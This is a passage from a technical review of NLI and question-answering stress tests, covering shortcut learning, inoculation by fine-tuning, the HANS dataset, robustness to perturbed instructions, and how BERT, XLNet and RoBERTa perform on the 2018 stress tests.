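Antonyms accounted for only about 5% of the sampled errors, yet the antonym test has the lowest scores in the table. The test measures how badly a model handles antonyms, but few pairs in the ordinary test set depend on them.

Five of the six models scored less than half of what random guessing would, which requires a consistent bias towards the wrong answer. Naik and colleagues found that, on average, 86.4% of the errors by the four RepEval and InferSent models were predictions of "entailment", and 99.8% were for the ensemble by Chen and colleagues. A model that relies on word overlap treats two sentences that differ in one word as nearly identical. Errors in the labels cannot explain such low scores, since a perfect model would still get around 86%.

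High scores on this test would be much harder to interpret. Every pair in the set is labeled "contradiction", as Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) point out in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, so a program that always gave that answer would score 100% without reading either sentence. RiverCorners may therefore have scored 36.4% because it recognized more antonyms than the others, or merely because it had a weaker bias toward answering "entailment". A tester could separate the two explanations by adding pairs in which a synonym replaces the original word and the right answer is entailment.

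Some indirect evidence suggests that the models had learned particular antonyms. Naik and colleagues compared 171 items that both RiverCorners and the Chen ensemble got right with 982 that both got wrong. Of the antonym pairs in the correct items, 89.8% had appeared in a contradiction in the training data, compared with 57.2% of those in the wrong ones. Seeing a pair in training evidently helped, but the models still failed on many pairs they had seen. The antonym pairs that the ensemble recognised were nearly twice as common in the training data as those only RiverCorners recognised, so RiverCorners seems to have needed fewer examples.

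The type of antonym seemed to matter too. In a sample of 100 successes, 99 involved complementary antonyms, like alive and dead, where one term applies exactly when the other does not. The remaining one was relational, like husband and wife. Among 100 failures, 73 were complementary, 20 relational and 7 gradable, like hot and cold.

### Numbers from another source

No model did better than chance on the numerical test. Its premises come from algebra problems, a kind of text that MultiNLI doesn't contain, so a fall from 70% to 30% reflects both the arithmetic and the unfamiliar genre. The other five tests avoid this problem because they all start from MultiNLI sentences.

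The errors suggest that numbers were a large part of the difficulty. Nie and Bansal's model and the BiLSTM both failed on the same 4,337 pairs, and in 78.3% of these cases they answered "entailment" for a neutral or contradictory pair. This fits the overlap bias, since the rules change only a number and a couple of words. In most of the other errors, the models labeled entailments containing "more than" or "less than" as contradictions. Crowdworkers often used these phrases to write contradictions for MultiNLI, so the models had probably learned to treat them as a cue for contradiction.

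A year later, Ravichander and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They took 218 entailed pairs from news stories and changed only the number in the hypothesis, for example from 79 deaths to 80, which turned each pair into a contradiction. The accuracy of GPT, an early transformer from OpenAI, fell from 72.0% on the original pairs to 51.2% on the changed ones. Q-REAS, a program that extracts quantities and compares them by explicit rules, rose from 75.4% to 98.1%. Because the genre stayed the same, an unfamiliar genre can't explain GPT's drop. GPT had evidently been relying on the words around the number.

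They also ran the 2018 numerical set on more models. ESIM, a recurrent model with an attention mechanism, scored 21.8%, so the failure was not limited to sentence encoders. Neither GPT nor BERT reached 37%. Q-REAS did much better, at 63.3%, but was still far below the annotators' agreement with the labels.

The set has its own shortcut. Liu and colleagues found that a baseline with three simple rules gets over 80% of it right. Given how Naik and colleagues describe the set's construction, a baseline could reach such a score by answering "neutral" if the premise contains "more than" or "less than", "entailment" if the hypothesis does, and "contradiction" if neither does. It would be right on all the neutral and entailed pairs and about half of the contradictions, or roughly 83% overall, without comparing any numbers. Models trained only on MultiNLI could not have learned this pattern, so it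 did not inflate their scores, but it would inflate the score of a model trained on the set.

### What the tautologies tested

The word-overlap test is confusingly named, because it *reduces* overlap. In the example about the turbulent country, four of the hypothesis's six words have a counterpart in the premise. After the program adds "and true is true", only four of ten do. The test therefore covers only one of the two faults that Naik and colleagues had listed under word overlap, the tendency to answer "neutral" when two sentences have few words in common. The opposite tendency, to answer "entailment" when they have many, lowered the models' scores on antonyms and numbers.

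The errors fit this account. Wrong "neutral" answers made up 33% to 39% of each model's errors on the original pairs. On the word-overlap pairs, they made up 43% of the errors for Nie and Bansal's model and 74% to 86% for the other five.

The negation test was based on the observation that "no" and "not" push models towards "contradiction". Gururangan and colleagues had found negative words among the strongest cues for that label. Adding "and false is not true" should therefore have produced more wrong contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase over the original pairs for any model. Wrong "neutral" answers increased instead, as in the word-overlap test. They suggest that the other added words, "false", "is" and "true", mattered more than "not".

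The negation test doesn't isolate negation, although according to the project page each set focuses on a single phenomenon to avoid confounding factors. Average accuracy was six points lower than on the word-overlap test, but some of that gap could come from the tautologies' different lengths or the word "false" rather than from "not". A five-word tautology without negation, such as "and true is always true", would have made a better comparison. The researchers' retraining experiment is also some evidence against "not" as the cause, since a BiLSTM that had learned to ignore "false is not true" still failed on "green is not red". Alternatively, "not" may be too weak a cue, and a tautology with a word from Gururangan and colleagues' list, such as "nobody" or "never", would have produced the expected errors.

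The length-mismatch test also makes the premise repetitive as well as longer. It adds the same four words five times, which nearly doubles the length of an average MultiNLI premise but creates repetition that no natural long premise would contain. Naik and colleagues attribute the drop to lower similarity between the two sentences. The repetition may matter as well, especially for models that average over words, because almost half of the premise's vector then comes from the tautology. RiverCorners and the BiLSTM, which both use mean pooling, lost 22.7 and 20.5 points, while InferSent, which uses max pooling, lost 11.6. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because Nie and Bansal's model lost the most, at 26.0 points.

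Averaging reduces the effect of a single typo, which changes only one of the many vectors in the average. RiverCorners, the BiLSTM and CBOW lost between three and five points on the spelling test. The Chen ensemble lost about the same amount, which Naik and colleagues attribute to its letter-based word vectors, which still resemble the original when one letter is wrong. InferSent lost 12.0 points and Nie and Bansal's model lost 23.1. Both look up each word in a fixed table, where a misspelled word usually has no entry.

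## What a failed stress test shows, 2018 to 2019 and since

The accuracy of Nie and Bansal's model fell sharply once every hypothesis ended in "and false is not true". The drop has several possible causes. The model may be unable to learn that the added words carry no information. It may be able to learn this but not have done so, because its training data contained no such sentences. Or the test may have a flaw, such as odd wording or unbalanced labels, that lowers scores for reasons unrelated to negation. The score alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, and each calls for a different fix: a new architecture, more varied training data or a better test.

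To separate these causes, researchers usually train the model on some of the examples it fails on and then test it again.

### Training on one tautology

Naik and colleagues tried this on their own negation test. They copied every pair in the MultiNLI training set, added "and false is not true" to the copied hypotheses, and retrained two models on the doubled set. They then tested both models on the original pairs, the negation test, and a new version of that test with a different tautology, "green is not red". The table gives percentage accuracy on matched pairs.

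| Test | BiLSTM, before | BiLSTM, after | Nie and Bansal, before | Nie and Bansal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 70.2 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| "False is not true" | 51.4 | 68.9 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| "Green is not red" | – | 49.0 | – | 49.9 |

The BiLSTM almost closed the gap without doing worse on the original pairs, so its architecture doesn't prevent it from ignoring the added words. But it scored 49.0% on the new tautology, close to the 51.4% it had scored on the old one before retraining. The comparison has no score for the new tautology from before retraining, but the model seems to have learned from almost 393,000 extra examples to ignore only one phrase, and nothing about tautologies in general. Naik and colleagues argue that people ignore such distractions naturally, and that a model shouldn't need to train on the specific distraction to pass.

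The results for Nie and Bansal's model are harder to interpret. Naik and colleagues write that it got worse on all the tests, but their tables show that it gained about ten points on the negation test and lost 7.6 points on the original pairs. It also did equally well on both tautologies, so unlike the BiLSTM it had not simply memorised the phrase. The stronger model may have adapted less well because of its architecture or because of unsuitable training settings.

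### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A year later, Liu and colleagues turned this kind of retraining into a general diagnostic procedure. They compare it to inoculation, because a model that has already finished its training gets a small dose of the examples that defeat it:

1. Train a model on the original dataset. Measure its scores on the original test set and on the stress test, and call the difference the performance gap.
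2. Draw up to 1,000 stress-test examples for training, and keep separate ones for evaluation.
3. Continue training the model on the drawn examples until its score on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the data.
4. Measure both scores again, and repeat with doses of different sizes.

They distinguish three outcomes:

| Stress-test score | Original score | What Liu and colleagues conclude |
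|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original score | Stays the same | The original training data lacked variety, and the model can cope once it has seen a few examples |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model has a fundamental weakness |
| Rises or stays the same | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because one has an annotation artifact that the other lacks |

For NLI they used ESIM and the decomposable attention model (DA), which matches words between the two sentences without using word order. For SQuAD they used BiDAF and QANet, a model that combines self-attention with convolution, an operation on neighbouring words.

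| Test | Models | Performance gap after inoculation | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | ESIM, DA | Almost closed. ESIM needed 100 examples to close over 90% of it | Stays high |
| Spelling, length mismatch | ESIM, DA | Mostly still there | Stays high |
| Numerical reasoning | ESIM, DA | Closed, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for DA | Falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD (decoy sentences) | BiDAF, QANet | Over 60% closed for BiDAF with 400 examples, similar for QANet | Falls, by 7% for BiDAF |

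"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" (Liu et al., 2019) leaves out the antonym test because all its sentence pairs are contradictions, so fine-tuning on it would only teach a model to answer "contradiction" every time.

The results for word overlap and negation are the most striking. A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, and Liu and colleagues infer that models fail these two tests because of easily filled gaps in the training data, not because they can't handle meaning. They are right that the original failure was weak evidence about what ESIM could learn. But the evaluation examples end in the same words as the training examples, so a model can close the performance gap by learning to skip a fixed phrase. The BiLSTM's failure on "green is not red" suggests that models do this. Evaluating the inoculated ESIM on a second tautology would have shown whether it had learned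 only to skip the first.

For spelling and length mismatch, "fundamental weakness" is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. A model trained on the word-overlap test is given the same phrase 1,000 times, whereas almost every typo is a new string of letters, so 1,000 examples may be too few. Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems learned to handle the kinds of noise in their training data, but that noise ran throughout a whole corpus. Liu and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that ESIM fails on typos because it doesn't read individual letters. A version that also reads each word letter by letter improved no more than the ordinary version. On length mismatch, ESIM originally lost only 2.5%, so it had little room to improve.

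ESIM probably didn't learn to compare quantities from 100 or fewer examples of the numerical test. It could instead have learned the three simple rules that solve most of this set. These rules depend on where "more than" and "less than" appear. They conflict with the cues in MultiNLI, so a model that adopts them will do worse on the original pairs.

The damage may have a simpler cause. Liu and colleagues found that a comparison phrase in the *hypothesis* nearly always goes with the label "neutral", but by Naik and colleagues' description of the construction, the phrase should be in the *premise* of a neutral pair. If the premise and hypothesis were swapped in Liu and colleagues' training data, most of the entailed and neutral pairs had the wrong label, and fine-tuning taught the models false inferences.

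The choice of learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model's parameters, could also have made the damage look worse. Liu and colleagues tried several rates and reported the stress-test score from the rate that made it highest. The lack of improvement on spelling is more convincing because even the best rate did not help. But a lower rate might have preserved more of the original score on the numerical and SQuAD tests.

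### What an inoculated model has learned

In Adversarial SQuAD the decoy is always the last sentence, so a model can improve by ignoring that position, as Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF had done. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) checked for this in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*. They used ELECTRA-small, a transformer whose exact-match score fell from 78% on SQuAD to 62.7% on the version with one decoy per passage. After inoculating it, they also tested it on passages with the sentences in random order, so the model could not identify the decoy by its position.

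They also picked the fine-tuning examples on which the model's F1 score had varied most over five passes of training, rather than choosing at random, on the theory that the model learns most from examples that are ambiguous to it. They report significant gains on the decoy set with minimal loss elsewhere. However, the fine-tuning examples came from the same decoy set, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that set. Shuffling also disrupts passages whose sentences refer back to one another, so a fair comparison also needs shuffled passages without decoys.

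Inoculation can also fail on a large pre-trained transformer. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, tested RoBERTa on an NLI task in which the premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia. One table gives 29 March 1979 as the release date of the album *Breakfast in America*, which contradicts the hypothesis that it came out at the end of 1979. Changing the month to December should change the label to entailment, and deleting the row should change it to neutral. RoBERTa often ignored such evidence and relied on the wording of the hypothesis or on facts from pre-training. Fine-tuning on perturbed examples did not fix these faults, and it lowered overall performance. The edits require a model to find the right row and reason from it, so it can't learn the answer from a recurring phrase.

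### Syntactic shortcuts and their repair

A more careful test makes the result of retraining easier to interpret. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced one to check whether models rely on the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. This rule gives the correct label for most such pairs in the MultiNLI training set, and the 261 exceptions may not prevent a model from using it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can learn a separate rule about negation and keep using the first.

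Their dataset, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets this rule and two narrower versions of it:

| Shortcut | The premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
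| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. Half the pairs are entailments, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The 2018 antonym test lacked this control. They also kept the sentences plausible, and where a template depended on the grammar of a particular verb, they used only verbs that appear in MultiNLI at least 50 times in the relevant constructions, so a model can't fail merely because the vocabulary is new to it.

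They tested DA, ESIM, the smaller version of BERT, and SPINN, a recurrent network that combines words in the order given by a grammatical analysis of the sentence. All four got at least 93% of the entailed pairs right. The next table gives their percentage accuracy on MultiNLI and on the HANS pairs that are *not* entailments. In each cell, the first figure is for training on MultiNLI alone, and the second is for training with 30,000 extra pairs generated from the same templates as HANS but including none of its examples.

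| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4 → 66.0 | 1 → 26 | 2 → 74 | 3 → 100 |
| ESIM | 77.3 → 77.6 | 1 → 100 | 2 → 100 | 1 → 100 |
| SPINN | 67.0 → 63.9 | 2 → 90 | 6 → 100 | 11 → 100 |
| BERT | 84.1 → 84.4 | 16 → 100 | 4 → 100 | 16 → 100 |

Before the extra training, every model nearly always answered "entailment", as the shortcuts predict. People also find the sentences harder than ordinary MultiNLI. Crowdworkers got 76% right, and three people with a background in linguistics got 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models' errors were nearly all on non-entailed pairs.

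BERT misjudged every pair in which the subject and object change places, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet the same version of BERT did well in earlier tests of subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the grammatical information but that training on MultiNLI had not taught it how to use that information for inference. The extra training supports this conclusion, since it raised BERT's accuracy to 100% without reducing its accuracy on MultiNLI.

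DA's result shows a real limit of its architecture. DA does not represent word order, so it treats the two sentences about the doctor and the lawyer as identical, and training on more examples cannot make it distinguish them. After the extra training, it still failed on most of the lexical-overlap pairs, and its MultiNLI score fell by 6.4 points.

BERT's perfect score could still mean that it had memorised thirty templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore retrained it five times, each time leaving six templates out of the extra pairs and testing it on those six. Some of what it learned carried over. Its accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100%, even though it hadn't trained on any such pairs from HANS. On sentences like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", which don't guarantee that the lawyer saw anyone, its accuracy rose from 22% to 98%. But it scored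 only 7% on pairs like "The senators paid in the office danced" and "The senators paid in the office".

BERT trained on MultiNLI alone labelled every passive example as an entailment, so it was right on all the entailed passives and wrong on all the others. When the extra training contained only non-entailed passives, its score on the entailed ones fell from 100% to 0%. When it contained only entailed passives, BERT still scored 0% on the non-entailed ones. Either way, BERT seems to have learned to give every passive premise the label that passives had in training, which in the first case meant replacing one shortcut with another.

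McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on other researchers' sentences about comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. These sentences use different vocabulary from HANS and a construction that HANS does not contain. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

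### Language models and damaged instructions

Large language models usually receive their task as a written instruction, so recent work perturbs the instruction as well as the text it applies to. One perturbed instruction can lower the score on every item in a test set.

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, searched for the edits that most harmed the performance of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Google's Flan-T5 Large. They used the attack programs DeepWordBug, which makes typos ("Evaluane the sentiment"), and TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones ("Estimating the emotion"). The tasks were judging grammar, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether a passage answers a question.

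Their best remedy was self-denoising, in which a model first tries to restore the clean instruction and then follows the restored version. They tried it both without extra training and after fine-tuning on 2,882 pairs of clean and perturbed text. They also tried representation alignment, which trains a model to process a perturbed instruction as it would the clean one. The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy.

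| Method | Word replacements | Typos |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Representation alignment | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Repeated self-denoising, no extra training | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Repeated self-denoising, fine-tuned | 7.2% | 3.0% |

On average, the fine-tuned version reduced the drop by 59.2%. It beat self-denoising without extra training overall, but only because it handled word replacements better. It did slightly worse on typos. Agrawal and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the training pairs, but the pairs include text perturbed by both TextFooler and DeepWordBug, as well as some of the 2018 NLI stress tests. So the result shows that the repair carries over to new tasks and instructions, but not whether it carries over to a new kind of perturbation.

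Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, added noise to the instructions used to teach models to follow instructions. They fine-tuned four Qwen and Llama models, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, on about 123,000 instructions paired with good responses. In some versions, they altered a quarter or more of the instructions by deleting words, deleting common function words specifically, or shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. They then tested the models on benchmarks with the same six kinds of noise.

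The gains were small and uneven. On exam questions in 57 subjects, with noise in every test instruction, the largest Llama model scored 71.4% after clean training and 72.8% after fully noisy training. The smallest Qwen model gained more on hard reasoning tasks, scoring 50.6% after clean training and 54.8% when half its training instructions were noisy. But it had scored 54.9% before any fine-tuning, so the noise only prevented a loss that clean training caused. The scores on school mathematics are difficult to use because they are lowest when a quarter of the test instructions are noisy and rise as the share of noisy instructions increases.

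Performance on clean instructions hardly suffered. Even when Alajrami and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on instructions with their words in completely random order, it did about as well on clean tests as one trained on intact instructions. They suggest this is because a model can often infer the task from the input that follows the instruction. If so, some of the robustness may come from relying less on the instruction, much as BiDAF learned to ignore the last sentence.

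The tests also include failures that aren't evidence of a weakness in the model. In one item, the program changed "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" to "Which sentence has the following adjective order". The new question has no answer, but the model still lost a point for not giving the answer to the original question.

Other methods train directly for consistency by penalising a model when its output probabilities differ between a clean input and a perturbed one. According to *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026), these methods have improved average robustness but usually treat an output as a single unit, even though a perturbation may affect only parts of a long answer.

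Training on perturbed data should be compared with ordinary fine-tuning. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports that perturbed inputs caused an average relative drop in performance of 78.2% in models without fine-tuning and 8.2% in models fine-tuned on perturbed data. But the drop was only 12.8% in models fine-tuned on clean data, which also did best on clean tests. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore account for about 93% of the improvement, and without that comparison all of it would have seemed to come from the perturbed examples.

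## BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa under stress, 2020

Researchers designed the stress tests of 2017 and 2018 around the faults of recurrent networks, which transformers soon outperformed on ordinary test sets. In May 2020, Aspillaga and colleagues reported how BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa did on the same tests. They used the six NLI sets and two altered versions of SQuAD, one with decoy sentences and one with noise in every word of the passage.

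They conclude that transformers are more robust than recurrent networks but still very fragile. Their scores clearly show the fragility, but the comparison with recurrent networks is less well supported, because a plain BiLSTM lost less accuracy than any of the transformers on two of the six NLI tests.

### Models and baselines

All three transformers were the large versions. XLNet differs from BERT mainly in its pre-training. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, while XLNet learns to predict the words of a text in shuffled orders, so its training text contains no artificial markers for hidden words. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture, better-chosen training settings and about ten times as much pre-training text. Aspillaga and colleagues fine-tuned each model for NLI and for SQuAD with the settings its developers used.

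For NLI, the recurrent baselines were Nie and Bansal's model and a plain BiLSTM. Their scores exactly match those in Naik and colleagues' 2018 paper and appear to be taken from it. Both baselines encode the two sentences separately, whereas the transformers process them together. The tests also target errors that Nie and Bansal's model makes, which puts it at a disadvantage in the comparison.

For SQuAD, the baselines were BiDAF and Match-LSTM. The BiDAF scores are identical to the F1 scores that Jia and Liang published in 2017, while the other models' scores are exact-match scores. F1 is never lower than exact match, so the comparison favors BiDAF. Match-LSTM is therefore the only usable recurrent baseline for question answering.

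### Scores on the six NLI tests

The table gives percentage accuracy on matched pairs. Brackets show the drop in percentage points for the four tests that alter MultiNLI pairs without changing their labels.

| Model | Original | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling | Antonymy | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 (25.7) | 59.0 (31.0) | 87.5 (2.5) | 85.3 (4.7) | 63.9 | 64.9 |
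| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 (18.2) | 60.0 (29.2) | 87.2 (2.0) | 83.5 (5.7) | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 (24.8) | 57.3 (28.7) | 83.7 (2.3) | 79.5 (6.5) | 64.6 | 56.8 |
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 47.2 (27.0) | 39.5 (34.7) | 48.2 (26.0) | 51.1 (23.1) | 15.1 | 21.2 |
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 (13.2) | 51.4 (18.8) | 49.7 (20.5) | 65.0 (5.2) | 13.2 | 31.3 |

Whether the transformers were more robust than the BiLSTM on word overlap and negation depends on the measure. They finished with higher accuracy, except that BERT scored below the BiLSTM on the mismatched word-overlap pairs (56.8% compared with 58.5%). But they also started about 16 to 20 points higher and lost more points. Their relative drops were larger too, at 33% to 34% on negation compared with 27% for the BiLSTM. Even after allowing for guessing, the BiLSTM kept more of its margin over chance on negation, at 49% compared with 45% to 48%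 for the transformers.

Under length mismatch, the transformers lost two or three points, while the baselines lost twenty or more. Aspillaga and colleagues had not expected the transformers to do so well.

The paper's text gives the transformers' losses from spelling errors as two to five percentage points, but its table shows losses of 4.0 to 6.5 across the matched and mismatched sets. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that self-attention is very effective at recovering the meaning of the whole sentence from the undamaged words. But the BiLSTM, which has no self-attention, lost only 5.2 points on matched pairs and 5.7 on mismatched ones, so self-attention isn't needed to explain the small losses. Aspillaga and colleagues also point out that a single typo in the hypothesis is a mild test.

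The largest gains were on antonyms, where the transformers beat the baselines by about 50 points. Aspillaga and colleagues attribute this to pre-training on large and varied text. They expected RoBERTa to do best because it had the most text, but XLNet beat it by more than ten points. They suggest that predicting words in shuffled order helps XLNet capture opposites. Their experiment can't test this, because XLNet and RoBERTa differ in more than the order of prediction. The correct answer in this set is always "contradiction", so a model more biased towards that label would also score higher.

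On the numerical test, the transformers scored well above chance, which none of the 2018 models had managed. XLNet and RoBERTa had nearly the same overall score, but XLNet did best on entailed pairs (90% correct) and RoBERTa on neutral ones (89%). Neither reached 74% on its other two labels. A model can get most of one label right by giving that answer too often, so these figures are weak evidence that the models can do arithmetic.

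Aspillaga and colleagues also examined the models' self-attention operations, called heads. Each layer of a transformer runs several heads in parallel, and each large model has 384. For one antonym pair, about people "sleeping up" and "waking up", they found that 2.9% of heads in XLNet, 2.6% in RoBERTa and 1.6% in BERT clearly linked the two opposites, or between six and eleven heads per model. Most of the attention went to the markers that separate the sentences or was spread over all the words. On a numerical pair that all three models got wrong, the expected link between the quantities appeared in 1% to 5% of the heads. These are single examples, and a few heads may be enough to carry the information, so the counts don't establish whether the models compared the words.

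### Repeated runs and a stronger recurrent network

Fine-tuning depends on a number called the seed, which determines the new output layer's random starting values and the random order of the training examples. Aspillaga and colleagues give one score per model, so a small difference between two models could be due to their seeds.

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned each of their models ten times with different seeds and ran the same stress tests. They also included ESIM, a recurrent network that compares the words of the two sentences before classifying the pair. The table gives mean accuracy ± standard deviation across the ten runs. The original scores are for mismatched pairs.

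| Model | Original | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Antonymy | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 90.0 ± 0.2 | 63.1 ± 1.7 | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 87.7 ± 0.2 | 79.0 ± 1.9 | 61.3 ± 5.3 |
| XLNet, large | 89.3 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 2.4 | 60.5 ± 3.3 | 87.3 ± 0.2 | 84.3 ± 2.1 | 62.1 ± 3.6 |
| BERT, large | 86.8 ± 0.2 | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 62.3 ± 1.6 | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 72.3 ± 1.0 | 49.6 ± 4.2 |
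| ESIM | 77.0 ± 0.2 | 58.0 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 1.1 | 74.2 ± 0.2 | 53.2 ± 2.0 | 21.0 ± 1.0 |

Zhou and colleagues trained on SNLI as well as MultiNLI, which may be why all three transformers did better on antonyms in their experiment than in the other one. Both papers show the same broad pattern, but several of the smaller differences between transformers fall within the variation between random seeds. For example, RoBERTa leads XLNet by one point on the numerical test, where two runs of the same model can differ by ten points.

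This variation is surprising for test sets with thousands of items, where lucky and unlucky answers should cancel out. Zhou and colleagues trace it to items that stand or fall together. If $C_i$ is 1 when a model gets item $i$ right and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of its accuracy on $N$ items is:

$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy})=\frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_{i}\text{Var}(C_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i,C_j)\right]$$

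The first sum covers the chance variation in each item, and the second covers the tendency of two items to be right or wrong in the same runs. Ordinary MultiNLI items have little in common, so the second sum is small. In the negation test, every hypothesis ends in the same five words, and a slight change in how a model treats those words can change its answers to many items at once. After adjusting for the size of the test sets, Zhou and colleagues found standard deviations up to 27 times as large as on the ordinary development set. A stress test with 10,000 items that use the same trick therefore provides much less evidence than 10,000 unrelated items would.

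ESIM's scores also show that part of the gap in the 2020 comparison comes from the choice of baselines. ESIM lost only 2.8 points on length mismatch, about as few as the transformers, and got 53% of the antonym pairs right, while the sentence encoders got about 15% or less. Its extra training data may explain some of its success with antonyms, but the advantage on length mismatch evidently doesn't require a transformer. A model that can compare the two sentences word by word can ignore the repeated tautology, whereas a sentence encoder has to encode it in the premise's vector without using the hypothesis.

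ESIM scored lower than the large transformers on word overlap and negation. It lost 19 points on word overlap, where they lost 22 to 27, and 25 points on negation, where they lost 25 to 30. ESIM, also a recurrent model, thus shows much the same pattern as the plain BiLSTM.

Zhou and colleagues also tested ESIM with ELMo, a set of word vectors from a pre-trained recurrent network. The comparison shows some of the effect of pre-training without a transformer. On a set of misspellings, ELMo raised ESIM's average from 69.3% to 74.0% and made ESIM's drop from its original score smaller than BERT's. On the two tautology tests, which add distractions, ESIM gained about one point or less.

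### Wrong answers in opposite directions

Aspillaga and colleagues found that when tautologies were added, BERT and XLNet erred mostly by labeling entailed pairs as neutral, while RoBERTa erred mostly by labeling neutral pairs as entailments. For example, RoBERTa would make this kind of error if it answered "entailment" for the premise "Then he ran" and the hypothesis "He ran like an athlete and true is true".

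| Model | Main error | Negation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Entailment becomes neutral | 93% | 83% |
| XLNet | Entailment becomes neutral | 91% | 61% |
| RoBERTa | Neutral becomes entailment | 85% | 89% |

The paper doesn't define these percentages, but BERT's 93% must be a share of the entailed pairs, either all of them or only those BERT got wrong. It can't be a share of all BERT's errors. BERT got 42.7% of the negation pairs wrong, and 93% of that is nearly 40% of the test set, but no label covers more than 35.4% of the pairs.

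Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that the words "false" and "not" may have caused the errors on the negation test. The word-overlap tautology contains neither word, yet it pushed each model in the same direction and accounts for most of the loss on the negation test. RoBERTa lost 25.7 points with the word-overlap tautology and 31.0 with the negation one, and BERT lost 24.8 and 28.7. Only XLNet did much worse with negation, losing 11 more points. As in 2018, wrong predictions of contradiction, which a reliance on "not" should produce, were not the main errors.

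BERT and XLNet may make these errors because, in ordinary NLI data, a hypothesis that adds something the premise doesn't mention is usually not entailed. The premise doesn't contain "true is true", so a model that fails to recognise that the phrase adds no information could reasonably answer "neutral". This doesn't explain RoBERTa's errors, which go in the opposite direction, and nothing in the experiments explains why they do.

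Aspillaga and colleagues also tested repetition by adding the tautology "and true is true" one to five times to either the premise or the hypothesis. They plot the results for XLNet and report similar behaviour in the other models. Repetitions in the premise had no visible effect. In the hypothesis, one copy cut accuracy by about 20%, but surprisingly, each further copy restored some of it, and with five copies accuracy was almost as high as on the original pairs.

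This is good evidence against the idea behind the word-overlap test. Each added copy makes the hypothesis less similar to the premise, so if low similarity caused the errors, five copies should cause more errors than one. Aspillaga and colleagues therefore conclude that lexical similarity isn't a strong enough signal to distract these models.

The result does not establish their other suggestion, that the models pay more attention to the hypothesis than to the premise. A premise in MultiNLI often contains material unrelated to the hypothesis, which a good model should ignore, but every part of the hypothesis needs support before the pair counts as an entailment. A model that weighed both sentences equally could therefore still react to the tautology only when it appears in the hypothesis.

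They also do not explain the recovery, and their inspection of the attention weights found nothing unusual. Perhaps the model treats a single "and true is true" as part of the claim but skips five in a row as a fault in the text. A test could compare five copies of one tautology with five different tautologies. If the model skips the phrase because it is repeated, accuracy should stay low on the varied version.

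### Removing the premise

Aspillaga and colleagues also tested whether the transformers exploit the annotation artifacts in crowdworkers' hypotheses. They had already trained the models on complete pairs, and they ran them on the development set with every premise deleted.

| Pairs | Most common label | RoBERTa | XLNet | BERT | Nie and Bansal | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 35.4 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 35.5 | 45.2 | 37.4 |
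| Mismatched | 35.2 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 45.4 | 38.3 |

The transformers did no better than a program that always gives the most common label. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude from this that transformers use both sentences and don't exploit the artifacts.

The test resembles the hypothesis-only experiments of 2018 but measures something else. Poliak and colleagues *trained* a model on hypotheses alone, which shows how much the hypotheses reveal about the label. The transformers were trained on the same hypotheses, cues included, but always with a premise. A hypothesis without a premise is unlike anything in their training, so their output on it shows little about how they treat normal pairs.

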